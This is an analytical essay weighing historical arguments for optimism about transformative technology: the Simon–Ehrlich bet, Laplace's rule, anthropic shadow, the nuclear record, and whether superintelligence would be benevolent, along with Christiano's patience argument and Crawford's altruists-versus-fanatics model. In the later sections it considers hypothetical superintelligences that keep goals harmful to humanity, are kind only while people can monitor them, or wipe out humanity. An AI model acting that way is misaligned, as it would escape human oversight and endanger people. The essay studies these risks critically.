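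Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024), in *How to Think about Progress*, object that people remember technology's successes and forget its disappointments. More people know about the moon landing and the end of smallpox than know that cancer researchers in the early 1970s expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. This is a fair criticism of people who judge technology by its famous inventions, but it doesn't affect the figures for child mortality, which include every child, not just those a successful invention saved. Disappointing technologies also tend to leave people about as well off as they were before. The cancer researchers' mistake is a reason to doubt forecasts of how soon technology will deliver its benefits, but it has little to do with whether technology will cause a disaster.

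### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Simon also thought the second premise was obviously true. He wrote that the prophets of doom of the 1960s and 1970s "were wrong across the board" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2012). His main example was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but not on that scale.

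In October 1980 Simon and Ehrlich made a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chrome, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the total price had risen by 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the price of the five metals together fell by 36 per cent. Econlib gives falls of 72 per cent for tin, 57 for tungsten, 40 for chrome, 18 for copper and 3 for nickel.

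Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* This is more than 36 per cent of $1,000, presumably because they settled in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 per cent in the decade, so the original $1,000 was worth about $1,600 in 1990 dollars, and 36 per cent of that is $576.

Simon's admirers still cite the bet as proof that pessimists are wrong about resources. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested this by working out who would have won in other years. Using the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2008, they imagined a new ten-year bet starting every year. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of these 99 bets, and 59.5 per cent of a similar set of 25-year bets. The decade the two men actually bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

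Kiel and colleagues conclude that Ehrlich would have won "by a wide margin", which is too strong. Their 99 bets overlap. A bet from 1980 to 1990 shares nine years with one from 1981 to 1991, so the data contain only about ten separate decades, and winning six out of ten is not a wide margin. The choice of final year also matters. In Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's 2009 working paper, the data stopped at 2007 and Ehrlich's average gain was 10.5 per cent. Adding the bet from 1998 to 2008 raised the average to 12.8 per cent. Unless they also revised older prices, that bet, which ended during a metals boom, must have gained Ehrlich about 240 per cent. An earlier article by David McClintick and Ross Emmett counted only the ten calendar decades of the twentieth century. They found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century.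 Both findings can be correct, because a few steep falls in price can outweigh many small rises.

Simon was therefore lucky in the decade the bet covered, but this doesn't show that his theory was wrong. Metal prices depend on wars, recessions, cartels and speculation as well as scarcity. Lawn (2010) adds in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show only how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how much of it is left. Suppose that prices would fall in 60 per cent of decades if Simon's theory were true and in 40 per cent if Ehrlich's were. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should then have given Simon's a probability of 60 per cent after he won, or 40 per cent if he had lost. People who call the bet decisive overstate this evidence, and they would probably have noticed its weakness if their side had lost.

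Other bets went differently. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows describes how the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from Hugh Ellsaesser, a global warming sceptic, when 1990 turned out to be the hottest year on record. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had been lucky and that his own opinion had not changed.

Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later challenged Simon to bet on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide, temperature, air pollution in Asia and the number of species. According to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026), Simon refused because he thought these trends had too little to do with human welfare. *Care to Wager Again?*, an appraisal sympathetic to Simon, reports mixed results on the trends Ehrlich and Schneider chose and mostly good results on direct measures of human welfare. Simon had some reason to refuse, since his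 claim was about human welfare. But a rise in temperature may harm people long afterward, so a forecaster who looks only at present welfare could miss a growing danger.

### Alarms that people heeded

Some warnings were correct. In the 1920s several scientists warned that lead in petrol would poison people, and it did for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

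In the ozone case, the worst didn't happen, but only because people listened to the warning, which complicates any count of false alarms. When the physicist Bob Park raised the possibility that warnings prevent disasters, Simon replied that people who warn of real trouble are helpful, but that he knew of no evidence that false warnings do any good. His answer about false warnings is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone tell imaginary disasters from those that people prevented.

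If most alarms were imaginary, technology is less dangerous than people fear, and a good future may be the default. If people prevented the predicted disasters, technology is as dangerous as they feared, and a good future depends on people continuing to act in time. Ehrlich's predicted famine was probably a mix of the two. He underestimated farmers, but people who took hunger very seriously also developed the new wheat.

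### Technologies that could end the sequence

Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* disputes the third premise, arguing that optimists use "data about one thing to forecast the future of an entirely different thing". It questions whether the success of the motor car is any guide to driverless cars, which can collect data about their passengers and may be open to attack through their networks. It also cites forecasters who, before 2008, did not allow for a collapse in American house prices because their data contained none.

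As it stands, this objection goes too far. Every new technology differs from earlier ones in some way, so if any difference were enough to rule out a comparison, nobody could learn anything from history. We can learn from motor cars at least that people can write traffic laws and make vehicles safer after accidents. The critic has to find a difference that would stop the usual process of correction.

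Extinction is one such difference. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and the United States began to phase it out in the 1970s. The lead harmed millions of people in that time, but there were still scientists to measure the damage and governments to ban the product. If a technology kills everyone the first time it goes badly wrong, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Simon's price mechanism doesn't help either. It works because a shortage raises prices gradually and people can make money by relieving it, but the danger of extinction may not show up in any price until it is too late.

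Simon knew that long trends can reverse, and in his Reason essay he gave the example of horses in the United States. The country had more than 25 million horses and mules in about 1915, after a century of growth in which railways and factories had created more work for them. By 1960 it had about 3 million, because cars and tractors did the work instead. Someone extrapolating in 1900 would have had a hundred years of data to support a forecast of further growth, and the effects of earlier machines would have given them no reason to expect what the tractor did.

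Simon also took a deeper argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Societies with customs that helped them survive are the ones that lasted, so people have inherited customs that favour survival and growth. But Simon said these customs can be relied on only where conditions are "not too different" from those of the past. People who expected transformative technology expected conditions to become extremely different, so they could not simply apply his conclusion.

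Simon mentioned nuclear destruction as a way civilisation might collapse, but went on to discuss pollution and resource use without giving a reason to think nuclear war unlikely. He and the futurist Herman Kahn edited a book of optimistic forecasts published the same year. According to lecture notes from the University of Oregon's *US Political Thought*, war was the only exception they saw to their expectations. Simon's forecast therefore mostly left out the kind of event that worried Vinge and Joy. This was reasonable in a book about food and minerals, but it is a serious gap in an argument about the whole future.

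### Laplace's rule

A formula shows how much a run of good outcomes can prove. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable the next success is when we know nothing about the process except its past results. He treated every possible success rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable at the start. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial will succeed is then:

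(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Suppose that an optimist lists 20 important technologies, from the steam engine to the internet, and judges that all 20 did more good than harm. If the unknown success rate is p, the probability of 20 successes is p²⁰. To find the probability of another success, we average over all the possible values of p:

∫p²¹ dp ÷ ∫p²⁰ dp = (1/22) ÷ (1/21) = 21/22

That is about 95 per cent, which supports optimism about one more technology. But if any one technology could be fatal, a good long-run future needs all of them to go well. By the same method, the probability that the next k cases will all succeed after 20 successes is 21 ÷ (21 + k), which is about 51 per cent for the next 20 technologies and about 17 per cent for the next 100. Even with a perfect record and no special reason to worry, Laplace's rule doesn't justify expecting technology to go well indefinitely.

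A bigger problem is that the rule assumes every case has the same unknown chance of going well. The steam engine could not have killed everyone, however badly people used it, so its success provides almost no evidence about a technology that could. Someone in 2005 who counted only technologies with a serious potential to destroy civilisation might have listed just nuclear weapons. With one success in one trial, the rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next case will go well. With no cases, it gives 1/2, but that number comes entirely from Laplace's starting assumption.

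Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, but he remarked that a person who knows why the sun rises should be much more confident than the rule allows. Knowing how something works can also make a person less confident. The owner of a car that has started every morning for ten years should disregard the rule if the fuel gauge is on empty.

### Whether survival is evidence

Optimists can also point out that humanity is still here. In a passage that MasterResource quotes, Simon wrote that people must be creators more than destroyers, "or else the species would have died out long ago". However, some philosophers and scientists think that survivors can't learn much from their own survival.

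Suppose the risk of extinction is either 1 per cent or 50 per cent per century, and at first both seem equally probable. People then survive for two centuries. The probability of this is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, if the risk is low, and 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, if it is high. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk is high falls from 50 per cent to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.98), or about 20 per cent. The expected risk for the next century falls from 25.5 per cent to about 11 per cent.

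The objection is that if humanity had died out, there would be no one to do the calculation, so people were bound to find that they had survived whether the risk was high or low. Some people therefore think the probability should stay at 50 per cent. They compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Someone who catches only long fish with that net has learned nothing about how many small fish are in the pond.

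Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made a related argument in *Anthropic Shadow* about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The title refers to past disasters that we can't find evidence of because they would have prevented us from existing. In one example, a huge eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. If there were 1,000 planets like this, 500 would have no eruption and everybody there would live. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only one in eleven would have an eruption in its past. The real chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times higher. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical records can make disasters look rarer than they are, and that we should have no confidence in estimates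 based on those records for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts the figure of one in eleven but rejects the conclusion. The survivors on those 550 planets know how many eruptions they have had, but they also know that they survived, which is more probable if eruptions are rare. He argues that these two effects cancel out, so a long historical record is a good guide to the real rate.

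A longer history shows how this works. Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find exactly one eruption. If the real chance is one in two per period, the probability that there would be one eruption and that people would survive it is:

11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 1/10 = about 0.05 per cent

If the real chance is one in eleven, the probability is:

11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 1/10 = about 3.9 per cent

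The second number is about 72 times the first, so the evidence strongly favours the lower rate. The 1/10 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Observers who could only exist if people survived should still believe what their records seem to show.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same information about volcanoes, and he sees no reason for them to draw a different conclusion just because they are the ones who would have died. The big holes in the fishing net could be evidence if the woman knew that somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond.

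Thomas seems to be right about this. The philosopher John Leslie used a similar case in the 1980s. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty good marksmen, and they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Thomas admits that his argument depends on a disputed question about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, so the matter is not fully settled.

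But survival gave early optimists less support than the calculation suggests. The drop from 50 to 20 per cent depends on people having been exposed to the same risk in both centuries. Nobody was exposed to superhuman AI or self-replicating nanotechnology in 1850 or 1950. Surviving two centuries without a technology is no evidence about whether people would survive a century with it, even if Thomas is right. Ćirković and colleagues focused mainly on natural disasters, and noted that man-made risks are generally difficult to learn about from the distant past.

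### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the best test because people have lived with them long enough to have a record. By 2010, nobody had used one in war for 65 years. An optimist could argue that people had invented something terrible and then shown they could live with it.

Laplace's rule gives this some support, but not much. If each year counts as one trial, 65 successes give a probability of 66/67 that the next year will also pass without nuclear war. The probability of another 65 such years is 66/131, or about one half. These numbers are crude, partly because the rule gives war a 50 per cent chance in the first year, which is far too high. Still, 65 years is a short time for judging a risk that might be around 1 per cent a year.

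War might also have started by mistake on several occasions. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account from the crew, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because of data from a training exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve more than five missiles.

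A pessimist will point out that peace in these incidents depended on the judgement of one or two people, and an optimist that they judged correctly each time. Suppose there were four incidents this serious. If each had a 50 per cent chance of leading to war, the probability of avoiding war in all four would be only about 6 per cent, so the risk was probably lower than 50 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability would be 66 per cent, and if each had a 1 per cent chance, 96 per cent. Peace is almost as easy to explain with a 10 per cent chance as with a 1 per cent chance, but a 10 per cent chance of war in each incident would mean that humanity had been taking appalling risks.

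The anthropic shadow hardly matters here. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record it, so we would probably know if one had happened. If an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening and leaves observers 90 per cent of the time, the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* gives an error of only about 6 per cent. The problem with the nuclear record is that it is short and contains some frightening near misses. It also concerns a weapon that does nothing unless a person decides to use it, which may not be true of the machines Good and Vinge described.

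### Applying the four tests

The argument from progress easily passes the first test, because it gives a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on the wish. Child mortality would have fallen even if no one had wanted to live for a thousand years.

Whether past progress meets the second test, favouring good outcomes over bad ones, depends on the prediction. Two centuries of cheaper food and longer lives are good evidence that ordinary technology will go on helping people, which is mainly what Simon claimed. They are much weaker evidence about transformative technology. The fall in child mortality from 43 per cent in 1800 to 5 per cent in 2010 is compatible with an AI killing everyone in 2050 and with an AI curing every disease. Simon's general point that people tend to solve their problems is more useful, because solving them makes a good future more likely. But it applies only to problems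 that leave people time to notice a mistake and try again.

The third test is what evidence was available at the time. The long trends were well known by the 1980s, and anyone could have looked up old metal prices before Kiel and colleagues did. Among the near misses, newspapers reported the 1979 alarm within days, but Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s and Arkhipov's in 2002. Simon could not have known about either man in 1984, but Kurzweil could have by 2005. A writer in 2005 therefore had less excuse for treating decades of nuclear peace as simple proof of good management.

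The last test is whether the optimists would have changed their minds if the record had been worse. Simon deserves some credit, because he offered to bet a week's or a month's pay on any trend in human welfare, in any country and up to any year. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* notes that he always admitted he could lose the 1980 bet. But he regarded price rises lasting a few years as temporary interruptions, so losing would probably not have changed his mind, and on his theory it should not have. A long fall in life expectancy might have changed it. Others applied his argument to transformative technology, but the trends they relied on could have kept improving right up to a sudden extinction.

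## The case from who would shape the future

Simon's argument doesn't depend on anyone caring about the distant future, because wanting money is enough to make a prospector look for copper. Another argument for optimism depends on the goals of whoever will make the big decisions once technology is powerful enough to remake the world. If they want a good future and can get most of what they want, a good future is likely, even if conditions are nothing like those of the past two centuries.

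Optimists had two reasons to expect the right people or machines to be in charge. The older reason was that very intelligent machines would be good because they were intelligent. The other, which Paul Christiano set out in 2013, was that people who care about the long run would gradually gain most of the influence, and that what they want is mostly good.

### Whether intelligence brings benevolence

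In 1996 Yudkowsky hoped people would build a superintelligence, and he set no conditions on its aims. He explained why in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He had concluded that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality", because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics and because nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial.

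His examples show that a mind needs some intelligence to reason about right and wrong, but they don't show that intelligence is enough. Fraud also requires a good understanding of other people, and a chimpanzee would be very bad at it.

In 1997 he tried to prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructs the argument from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). If p is the probability that life has a meaning, then:

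value of an action = p × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × (its value if life has none)

If life has no meaning, every action is worth the same, so that possibility can't affect which action is best, and he ignored it. He thought people needed a superintelligence to find the meaning of life because they had looked for so long without success. By this reasoning, if the machine then wiped out humanity, either extinction was right or nothing was, and building the machine would not have been wrong in either case.

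He could legitimately ignore the last term. His mistake was to leave out the case where extinction is wrong and the machine causes it anyway. He assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it, and that this "should" meant what people mean by "right".

Yudkowsky (1999) was still hopeful two years later. In *Re: purpose of AIs*, a message to a mailing list, he admitted that nobody could know what machines more intelligent than people would do. But he thought the result was "probably better" than sticking with humans, whose history might end in nanotechnological warfare. The danger of war was a reason to think the alternative was bad, but it didn't make the machines safer.

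Yudkowsky gave up the belief in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he described how designers might build benevolence into an AI, but he still thought of this as a precaution. He changed his mind decisively a year or so later, while plotting a science fiction story about a device that constrains the future without thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls noticing that the device, like natural selection and human intelligence, narrows the future to a small range of outcomes. An engineer could build a machine that did this for any goal. He now saw that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and turned whatever it could reach into useless tools, such as computers with no programs to run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's later attitude "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence.

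One reader of the 2008 post objected that human minds don't pursue a single fixed goal, and that nobody had to build a machine that does. This is a fair point about what engineers should build, but it doesn't show that intelligence makes a machine good.

### The philosophical arguments

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) defends that idea more carefully. He looks for a link between intelligence and benevolence in perspective-taking, the ability to grasp what life is like for someone else. Perhaps a mind that fully understood another creature's pain could not ignore it. Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, accepts that intelligence and benevolence seem unrelated at first, and that a callous superintelligence is not obviously incoherent. He also notes that a mind with sympathy for every creature would have no special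 loyalty to humans, and might not want "omnivorous killer apes" to continue as they are. So even if Pearce is right about benevolence, his argument offers little reassurance to an optimist who wants humans to survive.

Another defence combines two views from moral philosophy. Moral realists think there are objective moral facts. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. If both are right, a machine good at discovering facts would discover the moral ones and have some motivation to follow them. The philosopher Leonard Dung rejects this argument in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*. He expects that a superintelligence with goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, whatever its capacity for moral judgement. He gives tentative reasons to think this would apply to machines built with methods close to today's,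 especially reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it.

Internalism is probably too weak to support the optimists anyway. A smoker may sincerely believe he should quit for his children's sake, and have some motivation to, but still light a cigarette because his desire to smoke is stronger.

In 2012 Bostrom named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If this is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will be good, but the machines people build could still have good goals.

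A machine might also be kind because it benefits from being kind. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which Joshua Fox called this instrumental benevolence, as opposed to valuing benevolence for its own sake. Instrumental benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, reward and punish the machine, which people may be unable to do with a superintelligence. LessWrong's summary of a 2010 paper by Fox and Carl Shulman adds that people sometimes start being kind for the rewards and come to value kindness itself. A powerful AI is unlikely to change in this way because it would want to keep its current values, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

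*Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, a message on an old mailing list, suggested a way round the dispute by giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a default, while leaving them free to think about morality. The reasoning was that if there is an objective morality, they will discover it and revise the default, so people lose nothing by including it, and if there isn't, the default protects people. The plan is sensible only if people know how to install such a default and make it last. Another participant doubted that it would last, because an AI that learns would form new goals that could conflict with the original ones.

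### Christiano's argument

If intelligence doesn't supply good aims, people have to, and the future then depends on which people have the most influence. Christiano (2013) predicted in *Why might the future be good?* that the future would be much more altruistic than the present. He was a computer scientist who later became one of the best-known AI alignment researchers, and he published the essay in February 2013, a few months into the deep learning era.

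He thought it was a mistake to fear, as many do, that competition rewards ruthlessness and so will eliminate empathy as organisations and machines evolve. Suppose a philanthropist wants to fill the universe with happy people and an egoist wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the philanthropist spends everything on making people happy now, the egoist will expand and take over. So the philanthropist will gather and guard resources, just as the egoist does, and spend them on happy people later. Until then, competition gives neither an advantage.

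History doesn't look like this, and Christiano gave two reasons. First, animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, and evolution has instead worked through their urges to eat and breed. Second, people cannot copy their values reliably. Children grow up with their own values, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff, who slowly pull it back towards what most people think. Machines that could plan far ahead and pass on their values exactly would remove both obstacles.

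In that case, Christiano argued, natural selection would favour patience. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care how the next century is governed will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win this year. Suppose patient people start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. They would have only about 1.6 per cent after 50 years, but more than 99 per cent after 1,000.

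Yudkowsky and colleagues had been more pessimistic in 2010, expecting evolutionary pressure to favour the AIs that were best at reproducing. Christiano could accept that, because a far-sighted altruist also has good reason to reproduce. But he admitted that organisations that value growth for its own sake have so far grown more easily than those that want it as a means to something else. His argument works only if far-sighted planners appear before such competitors have won.

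The next step is about what patient people want. Christiano thought their values were mostly good, for several reasons:

- People judge the far future in a more public-spirited way than they judge their own affairs, even when nobody holds them to it.
- Most people want their descendants to act on considered values, and dislike the idea of fixing hasty ones for ever.
- Even people who care most about their own family or nation usually have some sense of fairness, and few want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves.
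- People tend to care about a wider circle once they have met their basic needs.

He guessed that a world run on humanity's combined long-term values would be worse than one run on his own values by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". He said that he was not well equipped to answer this empirical question and that he was going mostly on academics and intellectuals, an unrepresentative group whose members are more likely than most people to have read moral philosophy and less likely to belong to a militia.

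Finally, Christiano argued that deliberate altruism creates most of the value in a world, even when altruists control only 1 per cent of resources. Selfish people have little reason to create large new populations or to make sure that future minds can be happy. They might leave nearly everything to machines that experience nothing. He therefore disagreed with optimists who thought free bargaining between self-interested people would be enough.

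This conclusion depends on Christiano's view that twice as many happy people make a world twice as good. Also, for altruists with 1 per cent of the resources to create more than half the value, each unit they spend must do more than 99 times as much good as a unit that anyone else spends. Christiano called his case for this part "mostly vague hand-waving". His argument also has the uncomfortable implication that a few people who aim at something terrible may be able to create most of the bad in the world.

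### The transition to machine intelligence

A reader pointed out that Christiano was assuming a great deal. People would have to build far-sighted machines with stable goals fairly soon and give them altruistic values, and those machines would have to survive competition with cruder rivals. Christiano agreed that he hadn't dealt with the transition to machine intelligence, when values could change in important ways. He expected people to handle it, by which he meant a probability above 50 per cent, not 90 per cent. His main reasons were that everyone wanted the same outcome, and that nobody yet saw the obstacles clearly enough to be confident they were too hard to overcome.

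A shared goal is a real but modest reason for optimism, because people are more likely to succeed when nobody is trying to stop them. They can still fail, just as people in a burning theatre can block the doors even though they all want everyone to get out. The reader also questioned whether people did want the same outcome, since many AI researchers seemed happy to work on "heuristic soup", meaning designs made of many rough rules with no clear long-term goal.

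Not seeing an obstacle is harder to classify. It is evidence if people have looked properly, and otherwise it is just a lack of disproof. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some obstacle makes success impossible. If researchers would have had an 80 per cent chance of recognising it by 2013, their failure to do so lowers its probability to about 17 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17

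But if they would have had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability barely changes, falling to 47 per cent. In early 2013 very few people were working on the problem, and the machines in question did not exist to study, so the 10 per cent figure must be closer to the truth. Christiano's observation could therefore add only a few percentage points to whatever probability he started with.

He deserves credit for stating a number and for keeping it low. If a failed transition would usually lead to a bad future, then a good future can't be much more likely than a successful transition, however strong the rest of his argument is. His number therefore only barely supports the claim that a good future was more likely than not.

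### Altruists and fanatics

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examined the argument with the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to describe how groups gain and lose ground:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average, and it can spread by having children or by persuading people.

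Crawford first imagined only two groups, patient altruists who share Christiano's values and people who care mainly about the short term. If the altruists always spread faster, their share approaches 100 per cent. He said that altruists who start at 1 per cent and spread 10 per cent faster than the rest would reach 5 per cent within 7 years. His equation actually gives about 16.5 years. The ratio of altruists to everyone else has to rise from 1/99 to 5/95, which is a factor of 5.21, and it grows as e^(0.1t), so:

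t = ln(5.21) ÷ 0.1 = 16.5

To get there in 7 years, they would need to spread about 24 per cent faster. Crawford's other example is correct, since an advantage of 50 per cent would take the altruists to about 11 per cent of the population in 5 years and 60 per cent in 10. The slip doesn't affect his conclusions, but it matters to anyone who expects the decisive choices to come within a few decades, because with the 10 per cent advantage the altruists would need 46 years to become half the population.

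Crawford then added a group of fanatics. Religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists have cared a great deal about the distant future, and Christiano would hate the futures they wanted. Crawford started the altruists at 1 per cent with a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 0.2 per cent with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else at a rate of 1. The table gives approximate shares of the population, calculated from Crawford's equation.

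| Time step | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5.4 | 11% | 11% | 77% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

The altruists peak at just above 20 per cent of the population, when the fanatics already make up half of it, and then decline. They gain at first because nearly everyone else spreads more slowly. Once the fanatics have raised the average rate of spread above 1.5, the altruists' share falls even though they are spreading as fast as ever.

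The fanatics win because Crawford gave them the higher rate. If he had swapped the rates, the altruists would have taken over. He concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently, and gives an example that favours Christiano. In it, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, and each spreads at only 0.8 between turns. The altruists stay at 1.5 and eventually outnumber them all, because each fanatical group averages only 0.92.

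Whether altruists or fanatics will have more influence on the future depends on long-run averages, which nobody has measured. Crawford thinks altruism may appeal to more people in peaceful and prosperous times, while fanatics do well when people are frightened and want a strong group to belong to. Altruists may be better at cooperating and at judging evidence. Fanatics are more willing to seize power, and a small group that seizes power doesn't need many followers. He concludes that nobody should be confident of either outcome.

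Crawford also doubts that patience brings influence. Thoughtful altruists know that their plans could backfire and that their moral views could be wrong, so they hesitate to do anything drastic. Someone who cares only about the next few years may not hesitate. His example is Donald Trump, whose decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had effects that lasted far beyond anything Trump was aiming for. This objection is stronger if a few irreversible choices settle the future than if a thousand years of saving and persuading do. It also makes the fanatics more worrying, since they are patient too but don't share the altruists' doubts.

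Even complete control might not be enough. Crawford points out that altruists could fail to give an AI their values, or could succeed and later realise that the values were mistaken. He is surprised that Christiano, who presumably knew this, was so confident. That seems a little unfair, since Christiano had claimed only a probability of more than 50 per cent for the transition.

### Whether people would agree on what is good

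Christiano also expected that people would hold fairly similar values once they had thought them through. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse disputed this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of an essay series that MacAskill introduces in *Better Futures* (2025).

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people around the world agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. With enough technology, the first might design a life of undifferentiated bliss that the second might not think worth living. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after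 ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Forethought's essay also considers the argument about patience. It accepts that people who don't discount the future will save more, and may have more children, so their values will gain influence. But an egoist who wants to live for a million years is patient too, and so is a believer in a mistaken ideology. The process may also be too slow, if people make the important decisions soon and those decisions last.

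They also doubt that people become altruists when they have everything they need. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. This is some evidence against Christiano's claim that concern widens once people have met their basic needs. It isn't decisive, because a patient altruist might invest now to give more later, as Christiano's own argument suggests.

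The essay is more hopeful about trade between people who disagree. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. This somewhat supports Christiano's belief that a small group of altruists can achieve a lot. But people who can trade can also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless someone who does care hands over resources. If people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could cancel most of the good.

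Before writing the essays, MacAskill thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be less than 1 per cent as good as it could be. He now says 5 to 10 per cent. That is close to Christiano's estimate, though it sounds much gloomier. Christiano thought that a world run on everyone's long-term values might be a tenth as good as one run on his own values, and called that only modestly worse. He could be pleased with how much people had achieved in a future where MacAskill regretted how much they had missed.

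The early optimists mostly set a lower standard than the best possible future. MacAskill thinks humanity has a more than 80 per cent chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe such as extinction, and says the future could be wonderful compared with today while still being far short of the best. That might encourage someone who only wanted humanity to survive and live well. But an average of 10 per cent of the best future's value could mean that nearly every possible future is pleasant but well short of the best, or that there is one chance in ten of the best future and nine in ten of a worthless one.

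### How these arguments do on the four tests

Christiano's argument gives reasons that don't depend on wanting a good future. A pessimist could accept everything he says about patience and use it to predict that patient tyrants will rule for a thousand years.

The claim about patience does not favour good outcomes over bad ones. Patient altruists and patient fanatics benefit equally, so the ratio of probabilities is about 1. The claim that most people's long-term values are fairly good does favour good outcomes, and the optimism in Christiano's essay depends heavily on it. His impression of the people he knew is some evidence for that claim, but he could have learned more from a survey of what ordinary people in several countries want for the far future.

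Most of the ideas behind this argument were available before 2012. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that thrifty people would eventually live in bliss while everyone else lived at subsistence level. A careful optimist who knew the history of fanaticism could also have thought of Crawford's objection without his model. But there is little sign that earlier optimists used this argument. Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to inherit human values, and neither had worked out whose values would prevail. Christiano's essay therefore shows that someone in 2005 could have had a reasonable, if incomplete, ground for optimism, but not that this was why the optimists of 2005 were optimistic.

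The older claim about intelligence is a weaker reason for optimism. Intelligence helps a mind achieve bad goals as much as good ones, so it is not evidence for a good future over a bad one. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone does not tell anyone what to want. Yudkowsky already knew a version of this objection in 1997, and answered that the problem of morality was probably too hard for humans and might involve new physics.

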